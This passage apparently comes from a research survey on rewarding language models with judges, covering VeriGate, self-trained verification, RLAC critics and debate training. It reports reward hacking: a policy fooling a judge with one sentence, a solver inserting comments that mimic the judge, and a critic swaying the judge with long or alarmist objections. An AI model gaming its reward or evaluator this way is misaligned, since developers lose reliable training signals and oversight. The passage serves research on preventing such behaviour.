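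A larger reward model didn't help much. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter version of AceMath with the 72-billion-parameter version raised the average on easily checked tests from 62.0 to 62.8, but lowered the score on the 250 questions from 73.2 to 71.4, a difference of four or five answers. Most of the benefit of graded rewards seems to come from applying them to incorrect responses. When only those had graded rewards and every correct response got the same reward, the model still averaged 61.4.

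Training with a plain pass-or-fail judge comes closer to HERO's results than training with either of HERO's components alone. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge and mixed training problems, the policy scored 58.0 on the easily checked tests and 63.3 on the others, within a point of HERO on both. When the training problems were easy to check, HERO scored about four points higher than this judge's policy on both sets of tests.

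The pattern was similar for OctoThinker-8B, a weaker model that averaged 33.3 on the easy-to-check tests before reinforcement learning. Training on easy-to-check problems raised that average to 37.6 with the checker, 38.1 with the reward model and 40.1 with HERO. Training on hard-to-check problems raised it to 34.6, 35.4 and 41.0, respectively. But on the 250 hard-to-check questions, HERO scored 28.4 after training on easy-to-check problems, below the checker's 31.6.

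### Using the judge only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) does not mix the verifier's scores with the judge's. When a group of eight responses contains both passes and failures, it uses ordinary GRPO with the exact verifier. It uses the judge, a process reward model, only when all eight responses fail, because the verifier provides no signal in those groups. It ignores groups in which all eight pass.

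In an all-failure group, each step's value is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the response. VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation. Here is an invented example, with two responses for brevity:

| Response | Step scores | Sum from each step onwards | Advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mediocre steps | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | +1.36, +0.41, −0.54, −1.49 |
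| Two good steps | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8, 0.9 | +0.98, −0.73 |

The sums are meant to reward a step for leading to good later steps, but they also depend on how many steps follow. The mediocre response's opening is reinforced more strongly because three more steps follow it, and the second good step gets a negative advantage because nothing follows it.

Only differences within the group count, as in ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy therefore gains nothing from a style that raises every sum for a problem equally. Their proof doesn't cover a response that gains by having more steps than the others.

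They tested the method in training, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the judge. Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to satisfy this same judge with a single sentence. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact verifier, ordinary GRPO | 24.8% |
| Exact verifier, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
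| Judge alone, one score per response | 10.0% |
| Judge alone, a value for each step | 21.7% |
| One score per response, only when all fail | 26.7% |
| A value for each step, only when all fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the judge to groups where every response failed matters far more than how it assigns credit. With one score per response, the restriction raised the result by nearly 17 points, and assigning a value to each step then added about one more. The paper reports an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, averaging the relative gains on the six tests. The gain is 3.0 percentage points, more than two-thirds of which comes from AMC. The lead over Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, is only 1.2 points. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, VeriGate gained 1.6 points over ordinary GRPO.

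Agrawal and colleagues also trained the small policy only on the 2,969 MATH problems that it still failed on every attempt after one pass through the data. With VeriGate, the policy then reached 35.0% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% with ordinary GRPO. The judge's partial credit improved the policy's work on easier problems, but the policy still almost never solved the ones it was training on. The judge was also least reliable on harder problem sets, where VeriGate relies on it most, and gave many correct solutions low scores.

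### Letting the judge advise the policy

A judge can also help without affecting the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), a judge criticises the policy's attempt, the policy revises it, and an exact verifier rewards the final answer. If the judge praises a wrong solution, the policy loses a chance to correct it but gets no reward for the judge's error.

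This method aims to stop the judge from accepting the policy's plausible mistakes. A model often misses such mistakes until it sees a reference solution, so the method runs the same model on each attempt twice, once with the reference and once without. It then trains the model to give, without the reference, the verdicts and criticism it would give with it. The model also receives a reward for correct verdicts. Because all the attempts come from the policy, the judge learns from the errors it will have to catch.

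The experiments used Qwen3-8B as both policy and judge, on competition problems that it solved less than a fifth of the time. When the trained and untrained judges accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of those accepted by the trained judge were correct. Training the judge only to give the right verdict helped revision much less, as did an imitation of DeepSeek's meta-verifier that used GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier.

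Wu and Raghunathan then trained the policy with the judge's criticism, starting from a version that ordinary reinforcement learning no longer improved. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt and after 20 rounds of revision.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With criticism from the untrained judge | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With criticism from the trained judge | 31.2% | 43.3% |

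The policy's first attempts improved by 7.5 points, although it was rewarded only after revising. With the untrained judge, they still improved by 6.1 points, so most of the gain comes from practising revision. The better judge matters more when it also helps at test time. The exact verifier set every reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge retrained on the policy's mistakes would be a safer source of reward.

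### A critic whose objections have to be checked

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for tasks with too many requirements to check them all. One model writes a response, such as a biography, and a critic picks out one claim as likely to be wrong. An outside validator then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. The critic can't lower the writer's reward by inventing an error, because only the validator's finding determines the rewards.

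Training the policy and the critic together addresses a policy's tendency to learn the blind spots of a fixed judge. The critic also has to improve because errors become rarer during training. Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies initially contained about 12 wrong facts out of 34, so a critic picking at random would find one 35% of the time. By the end, they contained three out of 27, which lowered that chance to 11%.

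| Training | Share of facts that are right | Facts checked in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | |
| Reward model | 72.3% | None |
| Validator checks every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses what to check | 88.9% | 76,800 |

With Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that they didn't update. The share of correct facts was slightly higher than with the trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but this was because the writer said less. It gave about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with 22 with the trained critic and 20 before any training. Replacing the validator's findings with random labels gave worse results than no training. The method thus depends on a reliable outside check, and it doesn't penalise errors that the validator can't recognise.

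The evidence is weaker for programming, where the critic proposes a test case instead of a claim. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 55.1 over the benchmarks before training, 55.9 after training on a fixed set of tests, and 56.6 after training with the critic.

### Debate when no exact verifier is available

Many tasks have no equivalent of Wikipedia or a test suite to settle an objection. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One copy of the policy, the solver, answers a mathematics problem, and another, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge with fixed weights reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. The researchers used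 the exact answers only to measure the results.

Debate targets false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Without a critic, the solver soon found some by writing comments that looked like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained such comments. The reward rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver didn't develop this behaviour, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

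| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact verifier | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the exact verifier. Accuracy then held steady, which is the more useful result because a developer without exact answers can't tell when accuracy peaks. Debate took longer to reach that level because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train the critic.

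The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early runs it won on almost every problem by writing ever longer objections, which swayed the judge. The researchers had to limit it to 50 to 150 words, which may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the critic will usually exploit the judge without some such limit. They cite a study by Wells and colleagues with a similar set-up, in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

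Even within the limit, the critic used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that even a dishonest critic is acceptable, because developers discard it after training and keep only the solver. This holds as long as the critic's arguments push the solver towards correct answers. The researchers could confirm that in mathematics by measuring accuracy, but they would have to rely on indirect signs for the tasks where they intend to use debate.

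Kenton and colleagues also tried training the critic with exact answers, keeping the solver's responses fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may therefore still fail to convince a weak judge.
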